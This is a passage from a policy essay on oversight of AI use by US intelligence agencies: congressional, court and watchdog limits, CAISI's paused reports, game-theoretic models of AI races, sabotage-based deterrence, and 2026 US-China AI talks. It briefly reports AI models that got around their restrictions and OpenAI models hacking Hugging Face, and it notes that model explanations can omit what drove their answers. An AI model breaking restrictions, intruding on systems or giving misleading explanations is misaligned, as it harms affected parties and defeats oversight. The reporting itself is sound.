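The law requires agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities, including significant failures. The committees hold closed hearings and approve spending plans. They cannot veto a particular operation, but Congress can refuse funding or let a surveillance law expire.

This leverage has limits, as the fight over Section 702 showed. In early June 2026, Senate Democrats warned that Bill Pulte's selection as temporary intelligence director could make the law harder to extend (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal*). The law expired, but Pulte still got the job. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on June 17, in *Intelligence director hearing cancelled as Trump pushes for controversial voter bill*, that the cancellation of a Senate hearing on a permanent director guaranteed Pulte would start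 that Friday.

Members may also be unable to use what they learn. In July 2003, after a briefing on the warrantless surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". The secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the program. A senator briefed on a model's hacking ability under such rules would have the same problem, with technology that is harder to understand.

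In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. The public found out from Snowden's documents three months later.

### The surveillance court

The Chief Justice chooses the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 11 judges from the federal judiciary. They review the rules for Section 702 and receive reports of violations, mostly from the agencies themselves. The judges usually hear only the government's side, although since 2015 they have been able to call on outside lawyers and technical experts with clearances.

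The court can force changes. In 2011 Judge John Bates learned that upstream collection had been taking in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. He ruled that the NSA's handling of them was unconstitutional, and the agency changed its procedures. But the court had approved the program since 2008 without knowing about these messages, because the government had not explained the program properly.

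These judges never see most of the NSA's AI work. They do not supervise the agency's collection abroad under Executive Order 12333, its purchases of commercial data or its tests of AI models.

### Inspectors general and the privacy board

The NSA's inspector general can read nearly all of the agency's records and question its staff, but can only recommend changes and report problems to Congress. Inspectors general also depend on the president for their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

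The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews US counterterrorism programs. It can see classified material and publish advice, but it cannot stop a program. Its advice has sometimes mattered. In 2014 it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked an adequate legal basis, and Congress ended that program the next year.

The board normally has five members and needs three to conduct official business. Trump removed its three Democrats in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican who works part-time. Travis LeBlanc, one of the removed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that a single member could not issue board reports or guidance.

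LeBlanc and another former member, Edward Felten, sued. A judge ruled in their favor in May 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025), but the D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling in July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The case then waited for a Supreme Court decision on a related firing. In late June 2026 the justices found that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. LeBlanc and Felten will probably lose, though on November 13 James (2026) was still urging the appeals court to side with the board, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

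The board's staff still publish reports under rules that the board adopted in October 2024. Their April 2026 report largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might be making too few searches for Americans' information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union said nobody should take the report seriously. The doubts about independence are fair, but a later staff report, listed in PCLOB's *Events and Press*, found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigor.

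### How long programs stayed secret

An overseer who knows about a program usually cannot tell the public. This table shows how long the public waited to find out in seven cases.

| Program | Began | Came out | Years | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | Newspapers and the Church Committee |
| MINARET | 1967 | 1975 | 8 | Church Committee |
| Secret ownership of Crypto AG | 1970 | 2020 | 50 | Journalists who obtained internal histories |
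| Drug Enforcement Administration's phone records database | 1992 | 2015 | 23 | Justice Department, in a court case |
| Warrantless surveillance after September 11 | 2001 | 2005 | 4 | Journalists, with help from insiders |
| NSA phone records collection under court orders | 2006 | 2013 | 7 | Snowden, an insider |
| PRISM | 2007 | 2013 | 6 | Snowden, an insider |

The median is eight years, but the true median is probably longer, because the table leaves out every program that is still secret. The more recent cases look shorter partly for the same reason. A program that began in 2007 and will stay secret for 50 years cannot appear in such a table until 2057.

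Even a short delay in investigating matters more for AI, because developers replace their models every few months. An agency that used a model wrongly in 2026 might no longer have it in 2030. Investigators could read the paperwork, but they could not test how the model had behaved unless someone had kept a copy.

### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, describes AI in national security as a black box inside another one. She argues that it is hard for anyone to explain why an AI system produced a particular answer, and that classification hides the system from the public. The people who are supposed to check the agencies on the public's behalf can get past the classification, but they still can't easily explain the AI's answers.

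Suppose an NSA analyst gives a model 10,000 foreign phone numbers and asks which belong to arms smugglers. The model picks 40 and gives a reason for each. The reasons may sound sensible, but researchers have shown that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. If one of the 40 numbers turns out to belong to a journalist, an inspector general can ask the analyst why she trusted the model, but she may not know why the model picked that number.

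AI could also make some oversight easier. An inspector could ask the same model the same question with one fact changed, such as the person's religion, and see whether the answer changes. The inspector can't do this with a human analyst, who remembers the first question and knows that someone is checking. But the agency would have to keep a copy of the model and a record of what the analyst asked. The public text of NSPM-11 does not require either.

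### Requests without orders

A company that receives a Section 702 directive can challenge it in court, and an inspector general can find the directive years later. But the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research may have left few records beyond a calendar entry and some notes.

The committees might not hear about such a request promptly. They are entitled to information about intelligence activities, and officials could argue that asking an American company to be careful with its research is not an intelligence activity. Courts normally act only when someone with a legal injury sues. A company that wants good relations with the government has little reason to sue, and an outside researcher who would have used the company's findings may never learn that they existed.

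In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing other people's speech. The ruling could help a researcher if an agency threatened a company to stop it from publishing the researcher's work. But the researcher would have to show that the agency made a threat and not just a request, which is hard without a record of what the officials said.

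### What a model infers

Surveillance law mostly regulates how agencies collect, keep and search data, and much less what they infer from it. An agency might hold an American's public posts, location records it bought, and a few messages she sent to a foreign target. A model could combine these to infer that she has cancer or is about to leave her husband. If the agency obtained each piece lawfully, it may not need a warrant to make that inference.

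In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for a week or more of a person's phone location history, because such records reveal so much when combined. But the government has argued that the decision does not apply to data it buys.

AI could also make existing statistics less useful. The FBI's yearly count of its searches for Americans' information covers searches that use identifying terms, such as a name or email address. An analyst could ask a model to read a large set of messages and list anyone who seems sympathetic to a foreign group. The list might include 200 Americans whose names nobody had typed in. The government could decide to count each person listed, but it would first have to recognize the problem.

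If the law and an agency's own rules allow a use of AI, the supplier's contract may be the only restriction on it. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was one such restriction, but the company could not see whether the Pentagon obeyed it. A contract is a poor substitute for a law, because a company negotiates it in private and can give up the restriction to win the next deal.

### The dispute over CAISI's reports

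CAISI, the civilian testing center, used to publish some of its findings. On May 1, 2026, for example, it released an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four days later it announced agreements to test models from three more American companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had favored innovation without guardrails.

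On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Trump's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials and says the instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies.

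In a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings "to the extent possible", which would still allow it to withhold dangerous details. He argued that published findings help outside researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models.

In August the White House finished the testing framework that was the reported reason for the pause, but CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it had stopped. Two anonymous former officials told the AP that the center, which has a new name and no permanent leader, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

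Some critics fear that the White House will alter or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Cairncross left his post in November (Otto, 2026, *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director*), so a successor will have to decide whether to keep the restriction.

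There are good reasons to withhold some results. A criminal could use a detailed ranking of hacking ability to choose which model to steal, and DeepSeek could use a report on its weaknesses to fix them. But stopping all reports also hides findings that carry little risk, such as how often a model that anyone can download gives wrong answers. Britain's AI Security Institute has kept publishing results on American models, so Americans can now learn more about them from the British government than from their own.

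### Accountability under NSPM-11

In NSPM-11, Trump told national security agencies not to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for obeying these rules, according to the text the White House published. Trump also gave officials until early September 2026 to write a policy that includes reporting requirements and governs AI in national security systems.

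The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, considers this far too vague. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) compares the memorandum with the Biden-era NSM-25, which came with a detailed framework. The framework banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. It also singled out other uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum precautions. Trump rescinded both NSM-25 and the framework.

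EPIC also objects that Trump referred to the privacy of "American citizens", because US privacy protections cover many noncitizens too. This is a reasonable complaint about the drafting, but the wording probably doesn't create a loophole. Trump also required agencies to follow the Constitution and the law, and a memorandum cannot change the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which protects permanent residents as well as citizens.

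The lack of detail is a bigger problem. The ban on unlawful surveillance only repeats the law, so it doesn't prevent harmful inferences that the law allows. "Unauthorized" is not much of a limit either, since President Bush authorized the warrantless program of 2001. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) praises the clarity of Trump's commitments but calls their enforcement "thin", because he required no reports and created no dedicated body to check on them.

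The September policy could fill some of these gaps. Trump asked for it to follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate", and those rules require testing and impact assessments for high-risk uses. But he did not order its publication, and people who think an agency has broken the memorandum cannot use it to sue. Some of the rules may also be in the classified annex. EPIC is therefore right that the public lost specific restrictions and got mostly general promises in return, though Biden's framework had a similar weakness because it was also an executive document that the next president could withdraw.

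### Remedies and the case for secrecy

The NSA has good reasons for secrecy. A foreign ministry that learns which messages a model helped to read will change how it communicates. Hackers could use details of an unfixed flaw, and companies might stop sharing unreleased models if the government could not protect their trade secrets. But these are mainly arguments against telling the public, and they are much weaker against telling a few dozen more people with clearances, since more than a million people have held Top Secret clearances in recent years.

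Cleared outside reviewers could supply the technical knowledge that Rockefeller lacked. They would need access to the model itself, time to test it and permission to disagree with the agency in writing. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, have urged the administration to require independent testing.

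Keeping the reviewers independent is difficult because the executive branch controls clearances and the president can now fire the members of independent agencies. Congress could instead give the work to the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress and whose head only Congress can remove. But the office would have to hire more AI experts, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its inquiries.

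**Reports to Congress** would take less effort. Each quarter, the NSA could tell the intelligence committees which models it had tested, which releases it had tried to delay and what it had asked companies to stop doing, with the legal basis for each request. Officials would then have to write down requests that they now make by phone. Deeks has proposed going further and treating the riskiest uses of AI somewhat like covert action, for which the president must sign a written finding and notify Congress.

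Such reports help only if the committees act on them. Since 1976, the Senate has had a procedure for publishing classified information over the president's objection, but it has apparently never used it.

**Delayed publication** suits test results because they become less sensitive as other models catch up. Models with public weights are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so if CAISI waited a year after a model's release to publish its overall score, attackers could probably already download something as capable. The center could leave out any task that still depended on an unfixed flaw. The delayed scores would show whether the testers' earlier warnings had been right, though they would come too late to help the public decide whether to trust a new model.

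**Protection for insiders** matters because insiders revealed several of the programs in the table. Intelligence employees can take concerns to an inspector general and, through that office, to Congress, but they generally cannot sue an agency that retaliates. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained through official channels about waste and privacy violations in an NSA program, and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010. Their case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, but by then he had lost his career.

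Employees of AI companies may know about requests that the government never put in writing. A California law that took effect in 2026 protects workers at large developers who report catastrophic dangers, but a secret request to delay a model or stop a research project might not qualify as such a danger. Congress could let these employees report government pressure directly to the intelligence committees, including classified details. This would protect a worker who tells a senator about an improper request, but not one who publishes a method for breaking the encryption that banks use.

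## Does agency involvement speed up or slow down the race between states?

Agency involvement can speed up or slow down a race, meaning a contest in which rivals cut back on safety to be first. The effect depends on what the agencies find and what governments do with it. Spying can slow a race by showing that the other side is far behind, or speed it up by showing that it is close. Theft and secret state projects probably make a race worse in most cases. Intelligence has helped most when governments used it to check compliance with treaties, but the United States and China have no AI treaty.

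### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model in which teams compete to build the first powerful AI. It works like this:

- Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
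- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster for everyone.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks its rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

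In a race between two teams with a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose complete safety and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time, but its AI would fail in one of every ten wins. Its expected payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.49, so it has no reason to cut safety.

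If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. Against a rival that follows the same rule, a team with capability x and safety s wins with probability x − s. Its expected payoff is s(x − s), which is highest when s is half of x. Weak teams therefore take bigger risks than strong ones.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to worry that the other team will drop all its precautions. Suppose the capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0. The weaker team can score 1.0 with no safety at all, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without falling behind. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a limit of 1.

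| Capabilities | Risk if nobody knows any | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The last row shows that, surprisingly, the teams are more dangerous on average when they know more. Knowing the rival's progress removes the risk when one team is far ahead, but doubles it when the teams are as close as 1.2 and 1.0.

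The result depends on how hostile the teams are. With a maximum capability of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's. At those values, spies who accurately reported each side's capability to the other would make the race safer.

### When better information helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, but real research also involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number called decisiveness, m. The team with the higher score wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in scores. A team with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6, and 98 percent if m is 20.

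In one model, sharing information about capabilities makes a race safer unless decisiveness, the degree to which capability rather than luck determines the winner, is high. In a simulation with enmity set at 0.9, sharing stopped making the race safer at a decisiveness (m) of 6. When luck matters a lot, a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting corners on safety, so it can be careful. But if capabilities are secret, a weak team still suspects that it is behind and takes more risks.

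It is unclear which case AI resembles. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and frontier models mostly improve on a known method. That would make it dangerous for two close rivals to see each other's progress. But the race models also assume a finish line. If the loser gets a similar AI model three months later, losing does little harm, and neither side has a strong reason to cut safety. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will behave very differently, even if it is wrong.

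Neither model includes spying as a choice. In practice, one agency may see much more than the other, and both may misread what they see.

### The missile gap

The best-known case of uncertainty contributing to an arms build-up began in 1957. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

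American intelligence could not easily check Khrushchev's boast. U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union by May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down and the flights over the country ended. That August an American spy satellite, Corona, returned its first pictures. By September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimates sharply. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States then had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

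Better intelligence ended the scare but not the build-up, and the United States had over 1,000 of the missiles by 1965. Something similar had happened with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The Manhattan Project continued even after an American intelligence mission found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near success. Once a government has built the factories and hired the staff, it can find other reasons to continue.

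Other cases fit the model's prediction about close rivals. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite program a higher priority, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without starting a race, partly because its rivals did not know how far its program had progressed.

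These examples are better evidence about how fast governments build than about how many safety precautions they drop. The missile gap was mostly a contest over how many missiles each side had, whereas the models are about a single dangerous invention.

### Treaties that agencies could check

Intelligence later helped the superpowers limit their weapons. In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on "national technical means" of verification, meaning satellites, radars and interception. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring and not to hide what the agreements covered. In the 1979 SALT II treaty, they also agreed not to encrypt the radio data from missile tests if that would prevent the other from checking compliance. The treaty never formally took effect, but for several years both governments said they would respect its limits.

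The United States and China have worked together on this kind of monitoring. After the Iranian revolution of 1979 shut down the CIA's listening posts near the Soviet border, the two countries set up stations in western China to follow Soviet missile tests.

Monitoring an AI agreement would be harder, because satellite images do not show what a data center's chips are computing. Intercepted messages could provide some of that information, but an agency would have trouble using them in public without revealing how it got them.

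Access is also riskier than it was with missiles. A satellite photograph of a silo does not let a rival copy the missile, but an agency that gets far enough into a developer's network to see what the developer is training may also be able to steal the weights. A treaty would therefore need a way to check compliance without giving away the model. Developers could, for example, keep tamper-resistant records of how they used their chips, much as SALT II protected test data.

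Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's commitments (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

### What theft does to a lead

A state that is ahead can use its lead to be careful, and theft shrinks that lead. Soviet spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 1 and both capabilities known, a leader that is 0.6 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent risk of disaster. If theft cuts the gap to 0.3, the risk rises to 70 percent.

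Theft can also remove a reason for the weaker side to wait. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related research in which a larger gap can be more dangerous if the race is very hostile. In that case, theft might reduce the risk by narrowing the gap.

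The US government has used the danger from China to argue both for slowing down and for staying ahead. VandeHei reported that fear of Chinese theft was one of the concerns behind the code-breaking pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

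Both arguments can be right about different kinds of work. Security should come first if a rival can steal each discovery within weeks, but waiting is a disadvantage if the rival would soon make the same discovery anyway.

### Can sabotage deter a race?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could stop states from racing. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect a state to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to produce AI far beyond human ability. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford explains that states would fear such a project because the first country with such an AI could use it to build even stronger systems and improve its hacking.

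The sabotage could escalate in stages. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, poisoned models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. Signals intelligence agencies would probably do much of the work in the less severe stages. They would also have to monitor the rival's progress, since the threat is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it.

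Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes. An agency could overestimate a rival and attack a harmless project, or underestimate it and act too late.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. One of them later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit the other hard enough without nuclear weapons.

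Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They say states will be tempted to use sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the right measures could turn that temptation into stable deterrence. This is a good reason to plan for sabotage, but it doesn't show that sabotage would deter anyone.

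Past sabotage gives little reason to expect that an agency could slow a rival's AI program for long. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI developer can recover even faster because it regularly saves copies of a model during training. Secret sabotage also works poorly as a threat, because the developer may blame a failed training run on a bug. If the attacker explains what it did, the developer can fix the weakness.

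*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable to deterrence because it would slow both sides. But the paper warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would be left, which would be "dangerously unstable". This is a problem for the NSA, because helping American companies defend their networks also makes the milder forms of sabotage less likely to work against them. Helping them is still worthwhile, because the same defenses stop theft.

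### One national project?

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as capable as people. A single state project would have some advantages. The government would have fewer sites to guard, the project could pause without the risk that another American laboratory would overtake it, and China would have only one organization to negotiate with.

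In the race model, more teams usually mean more risk, which supports part of this argument. But a state project, especially one run by the military or an intelligence agency, could look more threatening than a group of companies that sell chatbots. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formula to both effects, with a maximum capability of 2 and all capabilities known.

| Number of teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
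|---|---|---|
| Five | 45% | 67% |
| Two | 23% | 42% |

Reducing the number of teams from five to two makes the race much safer if enmity stays the same. If enmity also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, the risk falls only from 45 to 42 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a merger that alarms China could reduce the risk very little.

Secrecy would add to the alarm. Outsiders can learn about companies' AI by testing the products they sell, and from staff who talk to journalists or change jobs. Chinese officials would know less about a classified project and might assume the worst, as the US Air Force did in 1957. A single project would also put the country's best AI under the control of a few officials, with fewer outsiders able to notice mistakes or abuse.

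In late 2026, the NSA tests models and asks companies to stop certain research, but several companies still compete to build the best model. The American system has some of the secrecy of a state project without its main benefit, which is ending that competition. Being more open about the testing rules would probably reassure China more than merging the companies would, and would cost less.

### The talks of 2026

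The Trump administration's public language about AI changed between 2025 and 2026. Its July 2025 action plan described "a race to achieve global dominance" and called for fewer regulations. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) contrasts that plan with the June 2026 directives on testing and security. Klare attributes the shift partly to models that got around their restrictions and to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos. He quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, who thought China might be closer to having a model like Mythos than many American policymakers hoped.

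That September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

Trump was less enthusiastic in public. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and before his summit with Xi Jinping he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department). Xi said AI development should always remain under human control. In July, China had launched its own organization for AI cooperation, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

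After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" and the Chinese government says "AI". The Chinese version says the next exchange was due in November, and the American version says by November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports the November timing.

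The channel could be useful even if neither side reveals how capable its models are. OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. If a model from an American company broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, China would probably suspect the NSA. A quick message could explain that it was an accident, and Chinese officials might be able to use their own intercepts to help decide whether to believe it.

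Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how their public positions differed. The day after the meeting, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. He said competition between the two countries would not affect this agreement.

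Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026). Compliance would also be hard to check. A missile launch looks the same from a satellite whether an officer considered it for an hour or approved a model's suggestion in two seconds. Intercepted orders might reveal the difference, but probably only after the attack.

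Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. Bessent thought China was probably many years behind in building its own chips. If he is right, the restrictions could preserve an American lead and leave time for safety work. They could also make China more hostile and more willing to steal technology it cannot buy.

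### A pause that China cannot check

The NSA reportedly requested a pause in code-breaking research, but China cannot easily tell whether this is a step away from the race. American companies may have stopped the work, or the government may have moved it somewhere secret. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, described the proposed rules as "nationalising" the research, according to Geo News. A Chinese official could reasonably read them the same way.

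The United States would find it difficult to prove that nobody was working on an attack, because it would have to open the companies' laboratories and the NSA's to inspectors, who might learn how such an attack would work. Outside reviewers reportedly found the companies' security weak, so Chinese hackers could perhaps check the companies for themselves, but they would have much more trouble checking the NSA.

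If China does not believe a pause is real, the pause gives it no reason to slow down. Such a pause can help only by preventing theft.

The United States and China share an interest in warning each other about broken encryption. The available clues suggest the new weakness might affect 256-bit elliptic curves generally. If it does, it could also threaten SM2, a Chinese encryption standard that uses a curve of that size. The two governments could agree to warn each other when a widely used algorithm needs replacing, without describing the attack. The NSA already did part of this with its public warning in December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
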